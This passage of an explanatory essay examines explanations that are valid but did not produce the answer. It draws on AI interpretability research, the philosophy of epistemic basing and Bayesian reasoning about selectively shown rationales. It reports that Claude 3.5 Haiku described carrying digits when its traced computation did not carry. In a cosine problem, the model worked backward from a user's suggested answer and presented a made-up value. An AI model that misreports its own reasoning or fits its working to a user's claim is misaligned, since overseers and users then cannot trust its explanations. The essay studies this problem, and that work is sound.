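# Valid explanations that were not the cause of the answer

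## What does it mean for a reason to check out but not be the cause?

People, courts and, more recently, AI systems give reasons for their answers, and sometimes those reasons hold up when checked even though something else produced the answer. A pupil might copy a result from a neighbour, then work out a correct derivation to hand in with it. A judge may settle a case on instinct and afterwards find the law that supports the ruling. Philosophers, mathematicians, lawyers and AI researchers have all encountered this, mostly under different names. Here, a *rationale* means the reasons or steps someone offers in support of an answer, whether or not they produced it. Whether a rationale supports the answer is a separate question from whether it describes what produced the answer.

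### The sum 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model is a neural network that computes a list of numbers, called an *activation*, at each layer and each position in the text. The raw numbers mean little to people, so the researchers built a stand-in for the model out of parts called features. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number that ends in 6. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others.

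Researchers found that the model used two parallel computations to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the sum, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" feeding a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other worked out the last digit, because the model had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combined the two results and answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

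The researchers asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). This is the method taught in school, and it works because the sum is 30 + 50 plus 6 + 9, or 80 + 15, and carrying the 1 adds the ten in 15 to the other tens. Anyone could check the answer by following those steps. But when the researchers traced how the model produced "95" in this same conversation, they again found the rough estimate and the last-digit lookup, and no carried 1.

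One possible explanation for the mismatch is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training adjusted the network until its sums were correct, regardless of the method it used. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying.

There is direct evidence for the last-digit lookup. The same "6 and 9" feature is active when the model predicts the year in a journal citation where the year is 1959 plus the volume number, 36. Replacing it with a "9 and 9" feature moved the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The evidence that the model doesn't carry is weaker. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their stand-in model copies the original imperfectly, so the original could perform a step that doesn't appear in the trace.

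### Valid, plausible, post hoc, causally faithful

A rationale is *valid* if its steps are correct and support the answer. It is *plausible* if people find it convincing, whether or not they should. It is *causally faithful* if it describes what produced the answer, and *post hoc* if its author constructed it after the answer was fixed.

AI researchers mostly take their terms for two of these, plausibility and faithfulness, from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg worried that a judge who sees a model's prediction that someone will reoffend might mistake a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that even an objectively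 correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by a different line of reasoning, as happened with the carried 1.

A post hoc explanation can still be faithful. Claude's account of carrying was post hoc, since Claude had already written 95. But a person who really did carry the 1 and mentions it a minute later also gives a post hoc explanation, and theirs is causally faithful. Nor does writing the steps first prove that they caused the answer. Language models often write out steps, called a *chain of thought*, before the final answer, but the model may have settled on the answer before writing any of them. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a pre-committed answer.

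Validity and causal faithfulness can each be present or absent without the other, which gives four combinations:

- Valid and causal. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 0.8, and the trace showed it taking the square root of 64. Lindsey and colleagues varied the final answer that the user suggested, and the model went on finding 8.
- Valid but not causal. This is the carried 1.
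- Invalid but causal. A pupil who believes that 6 + 9 is 14 writes down the 4, carries the 1 and gets 94. The working is wrong, and it is precisely how the pupil got there. A teacher can do more with it than with a copied 95.
- Invalid and not causal. The same model faced a problem containing cos(23423), which it cannot compute directly, from a user who claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand as 4. A later step multiplied the cosine by 5. The trace showed the model dividing 4 by 5 and then presenting 0.8 as the cosine. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755.)

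The cosine case could easily have belonged elsewhere on the list. If the user's figure had happened to lead back to the true cosine, the model would have worked the same way internally, dividing backward from that figure, but a reader checking the steps of its rationale would have found no errors.

### Three tests that go by the name of verification

Someone who says they have "verified" a rationale may have done any of three things, and the sum shows how much these differ.

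Someone who says a reason checks out may have checked that its steps follow. A *checker*, meaning any human or mechanical procedure that accepts or rejects a rationale, needs only the text to do this. The carrying rationale passes, and it would pass no matter who or what wrote it.

They may instead have checked that the method described would give the answers the system actually gives. Carrying passes this test too, because every correct method of addition gives the same sums. Correct answers therefore can't show whether the system carried or estimated the sum and looked up the last digit. Only mistakes could show this, and a system that adds well makes few of them. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) makes the related criticism that existing faithfulness tests for language models look only at outputs, so they measure whether the model is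 consistent with itself and don't examine the process behind the answer.

Or they may have changed the stated cause and watched whether the answer changed. Altering one factor while holding the rest fixed is called an *intervention*. Unlike the earlier checks, this is a test that the carrying rationale could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check must be able to refute an explanation, or it will count in favour of almost any explanation. The paper recalls that some methods for explaining neural networks give the same output even after researchers replace the network's learned weights with random ones. The output of such a method therefore does not show how that network works.

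A toy system shows the difference between a reason that fits an answer and one that causes it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small networks from scratch on arithmetic with a single written step. One chain reads 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. (Numbers wrap around at 97, as hours do at 12, so −1 becomes 96.) Their weaker definition, *consistency-based* faithfulness, requires the written step and the final number to match the correct chain for every prompt. They grant that a network can satisfy this and still be producing its step as a post hoc explanation. A network trained only on flawless chains might learn to compute the final number from the step "18 − 19", to compute it directly from the prompt and ignore the step, or to do some mixture of the two, and it would score perfectly in every case.

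Their *intervention-based* definition separates the possibilities by overwriting the step. Let A(x, s) be the network's final number given prompt x and written step s. In pure stepwise reasoning, A(x, s) is the value of s regardless of x, while in what Wang and colleagues call skip-step reasoning, it is the value of x regardless of s. These values are the same when s is correct, so observing the network's normal work can't tell us which kind of reasoning it uses. If we replace the 18 with 50, a stepwise network answers 50 − 19 = 31, but a skip-step network still answers 96.

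The networks learned to bypass the written steps if the researchers had corrupted them often enough in the training data. Below that threshold, the networks relied on the steps. They did so even when the data had no errors, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because one operation is easier to learn than two.

Like the pupil who got 94, the network that answers 31 has an invalid chain, and its answer came from the written step. A consistency check marks that chain as unfaithful. Wang and colleagues' stronger definition, "perfectly faithful," also requires the network to write the right step. It therefore covers both validity and cause, while *causally faithful* covers only the cause.

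### Intervening inside the network

Researchers can easily edit a step in a model's written reasoning. But a claim about which reason produced the answer concerns what happened inside the model, and to test it they have to change the model's activations.

Lindsey and colleagues tested how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it continues with "Austin". The trace suggested that the model first gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. If so, replacing Texas with another state inside the model should change the answer. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, without changing the original prompt. The model answered "Sacramento".

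*Activation patching* is a general form of the same idea. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with three runs. First, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris", and the experimenter saves its activations. Next, it reads "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome". Then it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the change in this context. If the answer doesn't move, the information that mattered was somewhere else.

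The result is usually a matter of degree. Let m be a score for how strongly the model favours "Paris" over "Rome". The share of the gap that the patch closes is then

ρ = (m_patched − m_Colosseum) / (m_Eiffel − m_Colosseum),

where a value near 1 means the patch carried over nearly the whole difference and a value near 0 means it did almost nothing. One high score is still thin evidence about how the model works in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for a pattern: patching a component restores the behaviour, removing it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves it, and all this holds on fresh examples.

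To confirm that a model carries the 1, one would have to find an activation that holds the carry and show that swapping it for the opposite value, known as patching, changes the digit in the next column and no other. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried this on a different model, the seven-billion-parameter Olmo-3, using pairs of sums chosen so that only one digit ought to change. Simple classifiers could read the carry from the activations, so the information was there. But across 64 test pairs, patching never produced the full answer that a changed carry should give. A more elaborate method, which learns what part of an activation to swap, did so in at most 12.5 percent of cases. So researchers can read information from a model's activations without being able to show that its answer depends on that information.

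*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports a compatible result from other models. While a model computed 347 + 231 = 578, researchers overwrote the part of the network that handles the tens digit with its state from 347 + 482 = 829. They tested whether the model would answer 528, with only the tens digit changed, or 628, with the hundreds digit also increased by the carry. The paper concludes that the models compute each digit largely independently, and that separate mechanisms probably handle carries.

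None of this settles what happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dalton allows that the failed patches may have targeted the wrong places, and regards Anthropic's 2025 results as suggestive, not definitive. If the model does run an undetected carrying step, its explanation of the sum was incomplete rather than simply wrong, as it now appears. The explanation would still omit the two computations that the researchers did find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open validation problem, since every available test is a proxy with its own assumptions.

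### Discovery and justification

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes roughly the view that the cause hardly matters if the answer is right, and finds it more productive to talk about what models can do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wants models to reach the right answer for the right reason, so that people can also trust them where nobody can easily check the result.

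Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, separated the *context of discovery*, how a thinker actually arrives at a result, from the *context of justification*, how the thinker defends it to others. His example was the mathematician whose way of finding a theorem differs from the published proof. He held that epistemology considers "a logical substitute rather than real processes", replacing the real links between the start and end of a train of thought with justifiable steps. The fact that the actual thinking went differently is therefore no objection to the reconstruction. Later philosophers restricted their field to justification and left the origin of ideas to psychology, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* entry notes that Reichenbach's own version was more complex and partly descriptive. By his standard, the model's explanation that it carried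 the 1 is a good substitute, because it gets from 36 + 59 to 95 by justifiable steps. But the researchers had asked the model how it got the answer, and it presented the substitute as what had actually happened. Someone who asks that question wants the real links, and so do the epistemologists who study *basing*, the relation between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it.

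## Is a belief justified by good reasons that did not produce it?

Someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason, just as someone can have a good reason for a belief without basing the belief on it. The American philosopher Donald Davidson built an argument on this point about action in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper that opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In one of his examples, you poison Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Either motive would fit the poisoning, and you may be wrong about which one made you do it.

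Davidson held that a reason for an action has two parts, an attitude in favour of actions of some kind (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing urge) and a belief that this action is of that kind. He proposed that when someone acts for a reason, the reason causes the action. Many philosophers of the time thought instead that reasons explain an action by showing its point, and that causes have nothing to do with it. Davidson borrowed an example from one of them, A. I. Melden, in which a driver nearing a turn raises his arm. The driver knows that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is how to signal, so he has a reason to raise it, but he might be waving to a friend. The reason explains the action only if he raised his arm because of it, and Davidson took this "because" to be causal. He argued for this largely by elimination, since his opponents had no other account of the link.

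*Reasons, actions, and the will* describes Davidson's proposal as so dominant that people now often regard it as an obvious truth. Some philosophers disagree. *Reasons for Action* (2011) argues that Davidson's account makes it hard to see what role the agent's own reasons play, and offers an alternative.

Davidson came to think that causation was only part of the answer. In a 1973 essay in the same collection, he imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to let go, but he didn't do it for that reason, or even intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Davidson despaired of spelling out how a reason must cause an action for the person to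 count as acting for that reason.

### Having a reason and believing for it

Beliefs raise the same problem, and epistemologists distinguish two kinds of justification. A proposition is *propositionally justified* for a person who has good reasons to believe it, even if they don't believe it. A belief is *doxastically justified* if the person holds it on the basis of good reasons.

Bondy and Carter, in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, illustrate the difference with Sam, who believes that it will rain today. In one version, Sam has seen a reliable forecast that gives a 95 percent chance of rain, but she doesn't trust forecasts and simply woke up feeling sure. She has a good reason but doesn't use it, so she has only propositional justification. In another version, she trusts the forecast and bases her belief on it, which gives her doxastic justification as well. In a third, she bases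 her belief on her weekly horoscope, which is a bad reason.

Nobody disputes these verdicts, so we can't use them to work out what basing is. Sam's belief about the rain might be based on the forecast because the forecast caused it, or because she regards the forecast as a good reason. Both conditions usually hold, since what we regard as good evidence tends to cause our beliefs. To choose between these accounts of basing, we need a case where only one condition holds.

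### The superstitious lawyer

Keith Lehrer supplied one in 1971. The following version comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*.

Someone has committed eight murders. All the evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed seven of them, and everyone believes that he committed the eighth as well. The lawyer, who has absolute faith in the tarot, comes to believe that his client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then goes back over the evidence, finds a very complicated line of reasoning that shows the client is innocent of that murder, and recognises that the reasoning is correct.

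But the crimes were so horrible that the lawyer, like everyone else, badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found. The reasoning lacks the emotional force to overcome that desire, and only his faith in the cards can. Without the cards, he would go back to thinking his client guilty, despite the proof of innocence.

Lehrer held that the reasoning gives the lawyer knowledge all the same. Other philosophers have usually drawn from the case an argument about basing:

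1. The lawyer's belief that his client is innocent is justified.
2. A belief is justified only if it is based on a good reason.
3. The complicated line of reasoning is the only good reason he has.
4. So his belief is based on that reasoning.
5. The reasoning neither produced the belief nor keeps it in place.
6. So a belief can be based on a reason that does not cause it.

### Causes, and what would have been causes

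Causal theorists reject the conclusion and hold that the lawyer's belief rests only on the cards. They disagree about which causes count. Bondy and Carter's *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon* distinguishes causal-history theories, which require the reason to be part of how the person came to hold the belief, from causal-sustaining theories, which require it to keep the belief in place now.

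The choice matters for post hoc rationales. The pupil copied a result from a neighbour and then worked out a correct derivation. If the pupil would now stay convinced even after learning that the neighbour had guessed, the derivation sustains the belief. Under the sustaining theory, the belief is now doxastically justified, although the derivation had no part in how the pupil got the answer. Lehrer designed his example to rule this out. The lawyer's evidence also arrives late, but it can't replace the cards as what sustains the lawyer's belief.

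Both versions have problems. Most people believe that tigers are native to Asia but have no idea where they learned it. If the original reason is gone, it can't be sustaining the belief, so the belief seems to have lost its basis. On a history theory, the original reason still counts as the basis, but so can a reason that the person has since rejected.

A belief can also help cause another through a deviant chain, without being part of the grounds for it. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, and his belief that he sees her rattles him so much that he drops his tea, scalds his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts.

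Kevin McCain's solution is to count only direct causes, meaning those that would still make a difference to the belief if we intervened on them and held everything else fixed. Seeing Sylvia affects the belief about the leg only through the tea and the scald, so it doesn't count. Unfortunately, this rule also excludes a good deal of reasoning. If Sally believes p, infers q from it, and then infers t from q, McCain's theory implies that her belief in t isn't based on p. McCain rightly replies that her belief in t still depends on p, but most people who reach a conclusion through a long argument would count its starting points among their reasons.

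John Turri suggests instead that the reason must cause the belief in a way that manifests the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of reasoning in a certain pattern. Similarly, a microwave manifests its power to heat when it boils water in the normal way, but not when it malfunctions, catches fire and boils the water that way. Miracchi Titus and Carter, in *What the Tortoise Should Do*, object with an imaginary drug that makes people believe running is the most important pastime for their health, partly by engaging their focus and determination. Someone takes the drug because they believe it will make them a committed runner. That belief causes the belief about health, partly through the person's own traits, but the person hasn't based the second belief on the first. Miracchi Titus and Carter think any purely causal theory will fail in this way, because it leaves out the person's own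 view of how the reason bears on the belief.

Marshall Swain tried to keep the causal approach and still agree with Lehrer. He allowed a belief to be based on a reason that *would* have caused it under certain conditions. Let c be the reason, e the belief, and D the set of e's actual causes. Then c is a *pseudo-overdeterminant* of e if c did not cause e, but would have if c and e had both occurred and nothing in D had.

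In the lawyer's case, we remove the card reading but keep his grasp of the evidence and his belief that the client is innocent. If he still has that belief, the desire that would have blocked it must be absent, so nothing stops the evidence from causing the belief. The evidence is therefore a pseudo-overdeterminant, and by Swain's theory the belief is based on it. This is different from asking what would have happened if the lawyer had never consulted the cards, since he would then have gone on thinking the client guilty.

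Swain's theory counts too much as a basis for belief. In Joseph Tolliver's counterexample, a physics student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period. She also knows how to calculate length from period. If she had not measured the length but still held both beliefs, her belief about the period would support her belief about the length. So Swain's theory implies that she based her belief about the length on her belief about the period, when she did the reverse.

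Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, adds the case of a doubtful lawyer. The way the cards fall convinces her that her client is innocent purely because of his character. The cards also lead her to dismiss good evidence that he couldn't have obtained the eighth murder weapon. Without the cards, she would not have doubted this evidence, and it would have convinced her. Korcz argues that Swain's theory therefore implies that her belief is based on evidence she in fact rejects.

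### Regarding something as a good reason

A different approach is based on what the person thinks of the reason rather than on what caused the belief. On the simplest kind of *doxastic* theory, a belief rests on a reason if the person believes that it is a good reason for that belief. The lawyer believes the evidence is a good reason for his belief, so on this theory his belief rests on the evidence.

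Critics answer that thinking something is a good reason for a belief isn't enough to base the belief on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ezekiel, who belongs to a cult and believes whatever its leader tells him. The leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but surely his belief that there is milk in the fridge isn't now based on his belief in God. Turri objects that a person can think something is a good reason for a belief and still decide not to base the belief on it. If the theory also makes such thoughts necessary, young children who have no concept of a good reason can't base beliefs on anything, and people can't base beliefs on reasons that influence them without their awareness.

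A deeper worry comes from Davidson. The basis of a belief is supposed to explain why the person holds it, but the lawyer's high opinion of his evidence doesn't explain why he believes his client is innocent, just as the driver's knowledge of signalling doesn't explain why his arm went up. Bondy and Carter reply that a basis may explain a belief without causing it. They would need to say how, which is what Davidson asked of his opponents.

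The choice of theory also affects how wrong people can be about their own reasons. Jonathan Schaffer imagines a "debasing demon" that makes someone believe on a bad basis, such as a guess, and later makes it seem to them that they had believed on good evidence. Bondy and Carter point out that this can't happen on the simple doxastic theory, because the belief rests on the evidence once the victim thinks of it as a good reason for the belief. A sincere post hoc rationale would then make itself true, at least as an account of why the person believes now, whereas on a causal theory it can be false even if it is sincere.

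Some philosophers combine the approaches. Robert Audi requires both a causal link and a belief that connects the reason to what it supports, so the lawyer's belief does not count as based on the good reasons. Korcz requires only one of the two, so it does count. To exclude Ezekiel's case, Korcz adds that the person's favourable view of the reason must arise from the reason and the belief it concerns, whereas Ezekiel's came from his leader. An obvious objection is that this either-or theory was made to fit the examples. Korcz replies that people take account of reasons in two ways, by being moved by them and by reflecting on them, and that a theory of basing should allow for both.

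### Is the lawyer justified at all?

Most of these theories are designed to fit an assumed verdict on the lawyer. Alvin Goldman rejected that verdict. He said that to the extent that he clearly imagined the lawyer believing solely because of the cards, it seemed wrong to credit the lawyer with knowledge or even a justified belief.

Korcz quotes Audi's reasons. If the cards had indicated guilt, the lawyer would have believed his client guilty despite having the same evidence. He would have believed in the client's innocence even if the client had been guilty. He would also have accepted other falsehoods about the crime, such as that the client's spouse did it, if the cards had indicated them. Audi thinks that if good evidence justifies your belief, it can't be mere luck that you don't believe something false instead.

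Korcz replies that Audi's objections depend on the cards being unreliable. If the cards are completely reliable and the lawyer knows it, the objections no longer apply, and we can still think of the evidence as adding to his justification. But then the cards are a good reason in their own right, and his belief is justified without the evidence. This undermines the original argument, which needed the evidence to be his only good reason.

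Bondy and Carter side with Lehrer about basing but concede more to the critics. They grant that the lawyer may lack knowledge, since he could so easily have drawn a different card, but maintain that his belief is doxastically justified because he competently *infers* his client's innocence from the evidence. In their simpler case, a lawyer works for a cabal of brain scientists who have arranged for evidence about her client's guilt or innocence to have no causal effect on her. She believes him innocent, reasons carefully from good evidence to his innocence, and recognises how strong the evidence is. She would let it influence her if she could. They question why the evidence's lack of causal effect should matter when she has made the inference.

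The answer depends on what an inference is. Bondy and Carter take their condition for drawing one from a case by Ram Neta, in which a dying philosopher called Roderick learns that his solution to a famous problem fails. He believes that this failure supports the conclusion that his life was worthless, but he believes the conclusion out of despair, so he hasn't inferred it. Bondy and Carter say that he lacks the belief that his *own belief* about the failure is a good reason for his *own belief* about his life, and that anyone who has this extra belief has drawn the inference.

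The extra belief may not help. If Roderick acquires it while he is still in despair, he meets the condition, but despair alone may still keep him thinking his life was worthless. Someone who was unwilling to call this an inference before has little reason to do so now. A causal theorist will likewise say that the lawyer with the meddling scientists has gone through a good argument for something she believes on other grounds.

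Perhaps Lehrer's lawyer could not exist. The example requires that, without the cards, he would accept the premises, see that they prove his client innocent, and still believe the client guilty. That state of mind is hard to make sense of. If his attitude doesn't respond at all to what he recognises as proof, it looks more like a wish than a belief. Otherwise, he hasn't really seen that the conclusion follows.

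We might instead be imagining a more ordinary lawyer. One such lawyer is in denial. At some level he believes his client is innocent because of the evidence, but he can't admit it until he consults the cards. Another is too upset to appreciate the argument, and the cards calm him enough to see its force. A causal theorist can agree that both could well know the client is innocent, because in both cases the evidence helps sustain the belief. On this diagnosis, philosophers disagree about the lawyer because they are imagining different lawyers.

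The published versions of the story support this to some extent. In the Encyclopedia's version, he recognises that the reasoning is correct, but it can't move him. In a summary by Jonathan Kvanvig that Bondy and Carter quote, public opinion would, without the cards, leave him unable to *see* that the evidence establishes innocence. The brain scientist example removes this ambiguity by stipulation, but the doubt about whether such a person is possible remains. Bondy and Carter concede that people may be able to draw inferences only if evidence moves them in normal cases.

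One can also defend Lehrer by giving up the premise that a justified belief must be based on good reasons. On this view, the lawyer's justification has to rest on the evidence, but his belief can have any cause. He differs from the Sam who ignores the forecast, because he understands his evidence and accepts it. This position is consistent, and it preserves the intuition that he has achieved something by working through the case. But when we hear that someone's belief is justified, we learn that they have a good defence of it, and no longer that they would have believed differently if the evidence had been different. The lawyer can defend his belief as well as anyone could, but, as Audi observed, a different card would have changed his mind.

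### The juror's position

The lawyer's argument is sound whether or not his belief is justified. Audi grants that the argument justifies the client's innocence *impersonally*, and that, other things being equal, it would also justify the lawyer in his belief if he held it on that basis. The same reasoning applies to anyone else in the lawyer's position.

Suppose the lawyer presents the argument in court. A juror who thought the client guilty knows the evidence it starts from, follows each step, and changes her mind. The argument causes and sustains her new belief, and she regards it as a good reason. On every theory above, her belief rests on the argument and is doxastically justified. The cards help explain how the argument reached her, since the lawyer might never have looked for it without them, but they are not among her reasons. If the causal theorists are right, he has given her a justification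 that he doesn't have himself. How confident she should be is a separate question, since so complicated an argument might contain a mistake she missed.

Her position changes if she relies on the lawyer for anything. She might stop following his argument halfway through and decide that he seems to know what he is talking about, or she might take a crucial fact on his word. Then part of her reason is that he is a good guide to the truth, so how he forms his beliefs matters a great deal to her. If he has so far consulted only the cards about his next client, it matters even more to a colleague deciding whether to trust his opinion of that client.

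## How strongly does a checked rationale support the answer?

The juror who followed the lawyer's argument step by step still had to decide how confident to be, because she might have missed a mistake. How much a passing rationale should change her confidence depends on how often she passes rationales for right answers and how often she passes those for wrong answers. The second figure is the *false pass rate*.

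Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two rates. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate for right answers ÷ false pass rate)

Suppose the answer is as likely to be right as wrong, and the checker passes 90 percent of rationales for right answers and 5 percent of those for wrong ones. Out of 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, 90 right answers and 5 wrong ones would have a rationale that passes. One passing rationale therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18, from 1 to 1 up to 18 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.95.

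A high pass rate for right answers doesn't by itself make a pass evidence that an answer is right, since a checker that accepts everything also passes every right answer. The probability that an answer is right after a pass also depends on the probability before it. If only one answer in a hundred is right before checking, the same pass raises the probability to only 15 percent.

### Fifty private attempts

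Now suppose the speaker may privately try up to 50 rationales, instead of just one, and show only one that passes. For a wrong answer, each attempt fails with probability 0.95, so all 50 fail with probability 0.95^50, or about 0.08. The speaker can therefore find a passing rationale for a wrong answer about 92 percent of the time, and for a right answer practically always. The ratio drops from 18 to about 1.08, and the probability that the answer is right drops to 0.52, even though the listener may be reading the same words.

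| Attempts allowed | Chance that a wrong answer yields a passing rationale | Probability that the answer is right, given one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.71 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.61 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.52 |

Failures that the listener doesn't see are the problem, because a failed attempt is 9.5 times as likely for a wrong answer as for a right one (0.95 ÷ 0.1). If the speaker showed one pass and one failure, the probability that the answer is right would be 0.65. With a second failure, it would be 0.17.

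If the false pass rate is zero, the search makes no difference, because a wrong answer will fail on every attempt. Formal proof checkers come close to this. When the rate is tiny, the chance that a wrong answer passes at least once is roughly the rate times the number of attempts. At a rate of one in a million, a wrong answer has about a one in 20,000 chance of passing in 50 attempts.

The figure of 92 percent assumes that, for a given answer, each attempt passes or fails independently of the others, which is often untrue of real attempts. If the 50 rationales are rewordings of one argument, they may all pass or fail together. In that case, 50 attempts help the speaker no more than one, and the probability stays at 0.95. However, a speaker who searches methodically can do better than if the attempts were independent. If exactly one of 20 versions of a bad argument fools the checker, a version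 picked at random passes 5 percent of the time, but a speaker who tries all 20 is certain to find the one that passes.

So with an imperfect checker, we need to know how the speaker found the rationale, which is a separate question from whether the rationale produced the answer. If someone reaches an answer on a hunch and then makes a single attempt to justify it, the rationale is post hoc, but passing the check still multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 18.

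### The clever arguer

In *The Bottom Line* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays more. Box B's owner pays more, so the arguer writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with true evidence for that claim. For example, box B has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often than empty boxes do. A curious inquirer would instead list the signs on both boxes, then write down whatever probability they support.

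Yudkowsky argues that once the arguer has written down a conclusion, the arguments added afterwards can't change how often such conclusions are right. The inquirer's conclusion depended on the signs, but the arguer's depended only on the bids, just as the lawyer's depended only on the tarot card.

But the blue stamp is real, and a listener who can't inspect the boxes has to decide how much weight to give it. Yudkowsky discusses this problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, using a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

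If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and the probability that it does is 0.89. If the speaker picks three heads at random whenever there are at least three, the probability is 0.59, because a coin that favours tails also gives three or more heads 70 percent of the time. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is 0.06.

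The listener should therefore consider both the stated fact and the speaker's rule for choosing what to say. The Monty Hall problem shows why. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens another door to reveal an empty room. The contestant should switch to the remaining door if the host always opens an empty room, but switching always loses if the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize.

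Yudkowsky also warns against using this reasoning to dismiss unwelcome arguments. Someone who already knows the case well has no reason to think that an opponent's one-sided argument leaves out facts they don't know, so the blue stamp keeps its usual weight as evidence. Suspicion makes more sense for someone hearing about a question for the first time and from only one side.

### When silence gives the speaker away

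A clever arguer finds it harder to mislead a listener who knows how much evidence there is. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom modelled a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product. The salesman can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, and he earns a larger commission the more the buyer purchases. In equilibrium, each party does the best it can given what the other does, and the buyer interprets each report with the salesman's motives in mind. In every such equilibrium, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase.

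Suppose a product's quality runs from 1 to 10, with each level equally likely, and the salesman can either prove the true figure or say nothing. If every salesman stayed silent, buyers would expect 5.5, so anyone with a product rated 6 or above would do better to speak. Silence would then mean 1 to 5, an average of 3, so those with a 4 or 5 would speak too. This continues until only a salesman with a product rated 1 has nothing to gain by speaking, and buyers assume that any product whose salesman stays silent is a 1.

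Milgrom's proof is more direct. The salesman could always reveal everything, so whatever he reports instead must leave the buyer with at least as high an estimate of quality as full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's habits is right on average, so her estimates must have the same average as under full disclosure. Since they are never lower and have the same average, they must be equal, and the salesman gains nothing by concealing.

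Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes the others are no better than the worst of these. The listener who sees one rationale out of a possible 50 is in much the same position, and by Bayes' rule she should discount it to 0.52.

Full disclosure depends on the buyer being able to detect concealment. Milgrom notes that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but he leaves open what happens when she can't verify N. A salesman with bad news could then keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

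Listeners often don't know how many rationales a speaker tried, because failed attempts need leave no trace. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the speaker was prepared to make one attempt or 50. A passing rationale should then leave her about 0.66 confident in the answer, compared with 0.95 if she knew the speaker was prepared to make only one. Honest speakers who make a single attempt therefore have a reason to make that number checkable. Scientists can do this by preregistering a study, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and planned tests before collecting the data.

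### Fitting the data and predicting it

Fitting the data is one kind of check on a scientific theory. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether successful prediction supports a theory more than *accommodation*, in which the theory's author builds it to fit the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the nineteenth-century dispute between William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell held that a theory can't predict a surprising result by chance, while Mill thought such successes would impress only the ignorant.

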